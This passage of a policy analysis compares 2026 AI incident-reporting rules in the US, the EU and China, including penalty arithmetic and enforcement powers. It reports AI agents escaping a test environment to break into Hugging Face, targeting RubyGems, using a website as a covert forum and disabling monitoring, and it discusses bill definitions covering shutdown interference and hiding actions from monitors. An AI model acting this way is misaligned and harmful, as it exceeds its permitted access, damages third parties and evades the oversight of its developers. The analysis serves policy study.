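A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that confidentiality and intellectual property are protected during this access.

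The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirements. This clause prevents officials from using the order as a basis for a licensing system, but it doesn't remove powers Congress has granted elsewhere, such as the power to demand information under the Defense Production Act.

A developer breaks no rule by never asking for a determination or by releasing a covered model without offering access. Secrecy may also discourage developers from volunteering. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's answers, and that a developer can do little to contest a designation based on classified evidence. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right have asked the administration to release information about the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous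 cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

TechTarget questions whether a company that sells to federal agencies, or is bidding for a contract, could comfortably refuse the voluntary review. That pressure could be effective, but it would not apply to a developer with no government business.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

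- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

If the companies keep these promises, the Accord could do some good. An outside auditor who had examined OpenAI's test environment in June might have found the weakness that its agents used in July. But each company picks its own auditor, and the Accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government.

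*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A court would need a statute, regulation or contract to enforce. The Accord is not a statute or regulation, and it is hardly a contract, because the government promised the companies nothing specific in return. It also has no deadlines or penalties. The FTC or a state could sue a company that falsely claimed to be honoring the Accord, but a company that skipped its audits and said nothing about it would face much less legal risk.

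In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Members of Congress had already drafted bills that would go further.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters were probably not responding to it.

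The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one. The company must also offer that technology to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill could therefore cover a software company that builds its products on another firm's model, whereas SB 53 covers only those who train models. The bill would not cover a laboratory that uses its models only in-house. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

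The Secretary would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Companies would not have to report incidents until that rule took effect. This is a weakness because the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 and never finished it.

The definition of an incident is much broader than SB 53's. It covers cases where a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no injury results. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

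However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that this exclusion would put the Hugging Face breach outside the bill. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would probably have the better argument. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had disabled monitoring during internal use, and that conduct fits the definition far better.

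Congress could keep the exclusion for shutdown orders and drop it for reports. HotHardware defends the exclusion by arguing that nobody wants to punish companies for stress-testing their models. That is a good reason not to fine a company for running a test, but requiring a report doesn't punish the company.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary would determine whether a covered incident had occurred. If one had, he could issue an emergency order requiring the company to respond in proportion to it. The order could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

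The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and if he did nothing, the petition would fail. A company that used its full 48 hours might therefore wait a week for an answer from the same official who issued the order. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Because the bill guarantees no prompt hearing before a judge, it would invite a due process challenge.

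Defying an emergency order could carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations, including failing to file a report, up to $2 million a day. Homeland Security could impose either penalty itself after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

Suppose again that the example developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, gains $10 million by hiding an incident and faces a 20 percent chance of detection. If it hides the incident for 90 days after discovering it, its report is 75 days late and it could owe $150 million under the federal bill. The expected penalty is $30 million, three times the gain, compared with $200,000 for one violation under SB 53. The federal bill's expected penalty exceeds the gain once the report is more than 25 days late.

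The penalty for not reporting an incident is still only a tenth of the penalty for defying a shutdown order, and it is also less likely to be imposed. Homeland Security would notice a defied order almost at once, but it might never learn of a hidden incident. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, the expected penalty for hiding an incident would be $400,000 a day, a fiftieth of the $20 million for defiance.

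But the larger penalty may also be less effective. A complete shutdown would cost the example developer about $110 million a day in revenue, more than five times the maximum fine for ignoring the order. The bill partly makes up for this by letting Homeland Security refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order enforceable through contempt.

These are maximum penalties, and officials must consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, which rewards a company for reporting late instead of never. A minor violation or technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so companies would probably argue that a slightly late report is a technical defect.

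### Other bills with a reporting duty

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is closer to the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

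The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to an under secretary in the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The example developer could owe $75 million for a report that was 75 days late, which makes the expected penalty $15 million. An earlier draft set the maximum at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under that draft, the expected penalty would be $200,000, and the developer would again save money by not reporting.

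The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the earlier draft's audits and data sharing could endanger trade secrets. The Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that doing without such auditors would be riskier. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for an incident. This power would cover development and internal use as well as release.

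Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no other sponsor and no action since he introduced it in June. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework, not yet a bill, under which developers would promptly report loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would leave incident reporting voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

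All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

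### The Senate's duty of care

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge such decisions in federal court. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

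Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. These would be strong investigative powers, but officials would need a reason to demand proof, and Reuters' accounts mention neither automatic incident reporting nor a penalty. It was also unclear what "reasonable" would mean. A duty of care therefore works best alongside a reporting duty, so that officials know when to use those powers.

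*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators do not appear to have introduced the bill since. Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

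### What the companies and the White House want

Anthropic has written a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research budget test would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue, to which SB 53's penalties do not apply.

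Anthropic is more cautious about stopping models. Its draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These limits would protect companies from rash or politically motivated orders, but they would also prevent officials from stopping a smaller danger before it grew.

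OpenAI's position has changed more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable models, but two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. After Trump's June order, he published a detailed framework for AI regulation, according to PureSource News, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. That call is compatible with a reporting duty, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept daily penalties or emergency orders.

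Trump has resisted binding rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, praises him for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and seeking to remove onerous regulations. On September 14 he said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. But most existing powers let officials act after they suspect something, and none gives the government a standing list of incidents.

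Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a veto. Or they could attach a reporting duty to a defense or budget bill that Trump would find harder to veto. The parties have not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

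### What only Congress can supply

A federal statute could reach every developer in the country, including those California would struggle to regulate, such as a Texas company that uses its model only in-house. Foreign developers would still be hard to reach, because the AI Kill Switch Act lets officials investigate abroad but does not require foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative.

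Congress could also connect reporting to classified testing, which state agencies usually cannot see. Federal agencies are already building the benchmark for these tests under Trump's order, and a statute could require developers to submit their models for testing. The agencies could then check the test results that developers report.

Testing models and reading reports cost money, which only Congress can appropriate. The AI Kill Switch Act requires CISA to write two sets of rules within 90 days and verify every emergency order, but provides no funds for this work. New York charges developers for the cost of administering its law, and Congress could do the same.

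The current proposals would send reports to different places. A single reporting channel would be useful in an emergency, when a developer should not be filling in several forms.

| Proposal | Who receives incident reports | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Homeland Security, after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
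| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Moran has sponsored one bill that sends reports to Commerce and another that sends them to Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement is the most practical, because state attorneys general can receive the reports and enforce the duty to report too. If a future administration lost interest in enforcement, a state could still sue.

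Advocacy groups want states to keep more than that. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states may exceed. Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that voluntary practices cannot replace enforceable duties.

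### Would federal rules protect the largest companies?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it helps big companies by burdening their smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that served its own interests. This suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic chose to write its own bill.

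If complying with a federal law cost every covered developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while the example developer would spend 0.0125 percent. The burden on the smaller company would be 80 times as heavy relative to its revenue. A company just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay below it.

Supporters can reply that the thresholds exempt nearly every startup, and that a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford a compliance team. The FRONTIER Act reserves continuous assessment for the largest developers. One national form could save a growing company money if it replaced three state forms. These replies are convincing for reporting duties, because incident reports cost little to write and only companies that have incidents need to write them.

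The case for applying shutdown rules to open models is weaker, because developers can't switch off downloaded copies. A strict rule could therefore favor companies that keep their models closed. When officials update the definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act, they must consider how developers release model weights, but the Act doesn't exempt open models. Congress could fix this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer runs itself.

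Trump's voluntary order could also favor the companies closest to the government, since officials help choose which trusted partners get a covered model first. A company outside that group would have to wait for a tool its competitors were already using. A reporting duty with a published threshold gives officials no such choice, because it applies to every developer that crosses that threshold.

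## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act already imposes a reporting duty of the kind that Congress debated in 2026. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duty through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and take their models off the EU market.

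### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether for payment or free. A Texas company that sells customers in Berlin access to its model therefore has to follow the Act, even if all its computers are in Texas. If it used the model only in its own Texas offices, the Act would generally not apply.

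Before a company from outside the EU places a model on the EU market, it must appoint an authorized representative (the Act's name for a domestic representative). The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. None of the three American state laws provides for a warning of this kind. But the Act doesn't require the representative to have enough money to pay the developer's fines, so the Commission's main leverage over a company with no assets in Europe is control of its access to the EU market.

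The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. It has no revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales has the same duties as its largest competitors. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts someone else's model as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original.

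A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission says the duty applies when developers know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The notice works much like New York's registration. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act.

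### Documents, risk assessments and incidents

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Some open models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model from theft. The Act requires the developer to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a reporting template and stresses that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make company lawyers less nervous about filing early.

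A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list has no threshold like California's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But "serious" and "undue delay" leave a lot of room for argument. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives specific deadlines for a first report.

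| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take days to find out whether a model contributed to a death. The second row also covers the theft of model weights when no one is hurt, which California's law leaves out.

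Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. As in California, a developer that doesn't monitor its agents may learn about an incident late and still meet the deadline.

### What signing the Code changes

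Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the Commission. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A developer that signs the Code can follow it to show compliance with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the size of a fine.

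The Commission can only punish breaches of the Act, so missing a deadline in the Code is not an offense by itself. But a signatory that promised to report a cyberattack within five days and took 12 will find it hard to argue that it reported "without undue delay". A company that never signed could make that argument more easily. California's safety frameworks create a similar problem, because the developers that promise the most take on the most legal risk. The Code reduces this problem by setting the same commitments for all signatories, so a company cannot quietly weaken its own version.

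Signing also commits developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, with some exceptions. The Act itself requires only that the developer evaluate the model, so a developer that hasn't signed could argue that its own staff did this well enough. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts, which is true only of signatories.

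### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If they don't work, it can use formal powers, which WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists in roughly the order a developer would face them.

The Commission can demand the technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false answers.

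The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if a developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office can demand access through the kind of software interface that customers use, or even to the source code. The detailed rules on access, experts and the developer's right to respond took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

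The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which limits or ends its supply in the EU. This does not stop the developer from running the model in its own laboratory or selling it outside the EU. The Act has no separate emergency procedure for models, so it would be a slow way to stop an attack that lasts two days.

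Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission doesn't have to use all these powers, or use them in this order. It can fine a developer for a false answer without testing the model.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies than from a fine. If the example developer earned a tenth of its revenue in the EU, four months out of that market would cost it more than the largest possible fine.

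### Fines for silence and for false answers

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models at 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 percent figure in some press reports applies to other violations, such as using banned forms of AI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets "turnover" as the whole corporate group's turnover, which would stop a company from using a small subsidiary to reduce its fine.

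The maximum fine for the example developer is $1.2 billion, or 3 percent of its $40 billion annual revenue. At a 20 percent chance of detection, that fine has an expected cost of $240 million, 24 times the $10 million that the developer gains by hiding an incident. Even at a 1 percent chance, the expected cost would be $12 million. The Commission will rarely impose the maximum, but it wouldn't need to, because at a 20 percent chance of detection, a fine of 5 percent of the maximum would remove the profit.

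The €15 million alternative applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A laboratory with €20 million in annual turnover could owe three-quarters of it, whereas SB 53's penalties don't apply to a company of that size.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to the same maximum for failing to answer a request for information or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). It has to show only that it requested the information and that the developer intentionally or negligently failed to answer or answered inadequately, not that the underlying incident was reportable. Under the American Defense Production Act, by contrast, prosecutors have to prove that a company acted willfully.

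This separate basis for a fine lets the AI Office press developers to disclose incidents by asking about them. Suppose the example developer hides an incident because its lawyers think the Act doesn't cover it. The AI Office then asks how many times the company has lost control of an agent. The developer must disclose the incident or risk a fine for its answer, even if its lawyers were right. If the AI Office asked every large developer this question each quarter, it would get much of the benefit of a personal certificate from the chief executive, although no individual would be liable.

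### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the breach was reportable in the EU, but that future incidents may not be. The main difference is that the EU's definition of an incident covers serious harm to property even when nobody is injured.

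It is still debatable whether this harm was serious enough. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents but found that they had not affected other models, datasets or packages belonging to its customers, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion was limited. That argument is much weaker under the Code, which OpenAI had signed, because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

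The harder problem is that the breach began during a test, and the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required a report. But OpenAI was testing several models, and the exemption ends for each model when the developer releases it. If any of the models involved was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it, even if they happened in a test. The duty is much less clear for the internal prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release.

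According to Punto Informatico, an official told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Suppose that in 2027 another developer is testing a single unreleased model, which escapes and breaks into a German hospital's network without hurting anyone. On this view, the break-in would be reportable. If the hospital were in Ohio, the break-in probably would not be reportable, even though the failure in the laboratory would be the same.

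The official's view makes sense as policy, but the Act's text offers little support for it. The Act's duties begin when a company supplies a model to others, and a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as a planned test outside the laboratory, so the exclusion is unlikely to cover an accidental escape.

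The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would let the Commission examine how a company contained its tests, but it would help less with an unreleased model from a company that had never sold anything in Europe.

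The Code partly fills the gap because signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle, which begins with the main training run under the Commission's guidelines. A cautious signatory would therefore report the hospital break-in. But a voluntary promise cannot extend the Act, and a developer facing a $1.2 billion fine would certainly argue this in court. The EU could settle the matter by amending the Act to require a report whenever a model escapes from a test, even if the developer has not released the model.

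OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after discovering its agents' role, so its report to the Commission came well within the Code's five-day deadline.

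In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company also had not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. As in California, the developer is the first to judge what the definition covers.

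### The first four months

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by August 26 it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The Commission did not name the companies. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

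On October 9, the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss losses of control. Five days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

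On November 6, the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen's remarks to reporters, including ECO's, showed that the reporting duty was not giving the Commission a full list of incidents. She said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

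It is unclear how binding these requests were, because, as Hardwareluxx notes, the Commission hasn't said whether it sent simple requests or made them by formal decision. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for answering it falsely. The AI Act, however, allows fines for any failure to comply with a request under the relevant article, so ignoring either kind would be risky.

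Both companies had replied by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any general-purpose model.

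Timing may limit what the Commission can do about the summer's incidents. Developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only in August 2026. OpenAI could object that the Commission may not punish it for something it did in May or July 2026. It would have no such defense if it gave misleading answers in November, so those may be easier to punish than the escapes themselves.

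### One office for the whole market

Critics doubt that the AI Office is large enough for this work. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Commission has since added 38 people to the office. Even if all 38 worked on safety, the office would have fewer than three safety specialists for each of the 30 or more companies that received its first requests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide.

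Only the Commission can enforce these duties. If it does nothing, a French or German regulator cannot step in, whereas in the United States three state attorneys general can each enforce their own law. The Commission also has to weigh other interests, including trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension. An independent agency would probably find it easier to ignore such pressure.

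Spreading the work among national regulators also has problems. EU data protection law usually puts the authority in a company's European home country in charge, so Ireland's regulator has handled many of the largest technology cases, and other countries have often complained about the delays. Because so few experts are available, it makes sense to put them in one office. The AI Office can also hire outside experts for evaluations, and the Scientific Panel can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

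The office also needs people to tell it about hidden incidents, because more staff alone would not uncover them. Help Net Security describes an anonymous inbox for employees and contractors of AI developers, through which the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. Including contractors is an advantage over SB 53. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the inbox, but EU law would offer her little practical protection if her employer identified and dismissed her.

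Companies that build products on another firm's model can also file complaints about that firm, but the public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A hospital attacked by an escaped agent would have no designated channel for a complaint unless it also built products on the model. The AI Office could easily fix this, and it should, because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face has already shown.

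### Why this is not prior approval

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The developer would not have to wait for the result, because the Act, unlike China's rules for public-facing AI services, does not require a permit to release a general-purpose model. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the day of release, though in some cases it can send the full version up to 15 business days later. The model can go on sale even if nobody at the office has read the report.

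Checking models after release suits a small office, because a shortage of staff doesn't delay every new model in Europe. It also means the public uses a model before the AI Office has checked it. If the office finds a serious danger three months after release, it can require the company to switch off access for European customers. It can do much less about an open model that people have already downloaded.

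## China's approval and filing system

In China, a company generally needs the government's agreement before it can offer the public a chatbot or an image generator. The rule comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilization" (roughly, those that could influence what people think or get them to act together). Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

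The Measures have no compute threshold or revenue test, and officials seem to interpret "public opinion" broadly. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) says the services on the official list include a dictionary, a hospital's app and the customer service assistant of the ride-hailing company Didi. A developer unsure whether the rule covers its product is therefore safer applying. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, so he has a commercial interest in more of them applying.

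In practice, China's filing procedure works much like an approval requirement, because a covered service should not launch until the regulator has accepted its filing. Chinese law generally doesn't let ministries create licenses through their own rules, which may explain why officials call the procedure "filing" rather than approval.

### Three procedures

| Procedure | Who needs it | Where the company applies |
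|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers whose algorithms could influence opinion | National online system |
| Generative AI filing | Public services that run on the provider's own, modified or self-hosted model | Provincial office, then the CAC |
| Registration | Public services that call a model already filed by someone else | Local or provincial office |

The algorithm filing is the oldest of these. It began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which video a user sees next, and a 2023 regulation extended it to synthetic media, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). A provider has ten working days after launching a service to describe the algorithm and submit a self-assessment. The filing is closer to a true notification because the service is already running.

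In the generative AI filing, the CAC examines the model as well as the service. The Interim Measures don't mention the filing by name, but the CAC uses it to carry out the security assessment they require. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a company needs the filing even if it only fine-tunes another developer's model or runs that model on its own servers.

Registration is lighter than filing. If a bank builds an assistant that sends customers' questions to a filed model, the local office usually doesn't review how the developer trained the model. The bank still has to moderate content, protect users' data and label AI output, and it may also need an algorithm filing.

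### One application from start to finish

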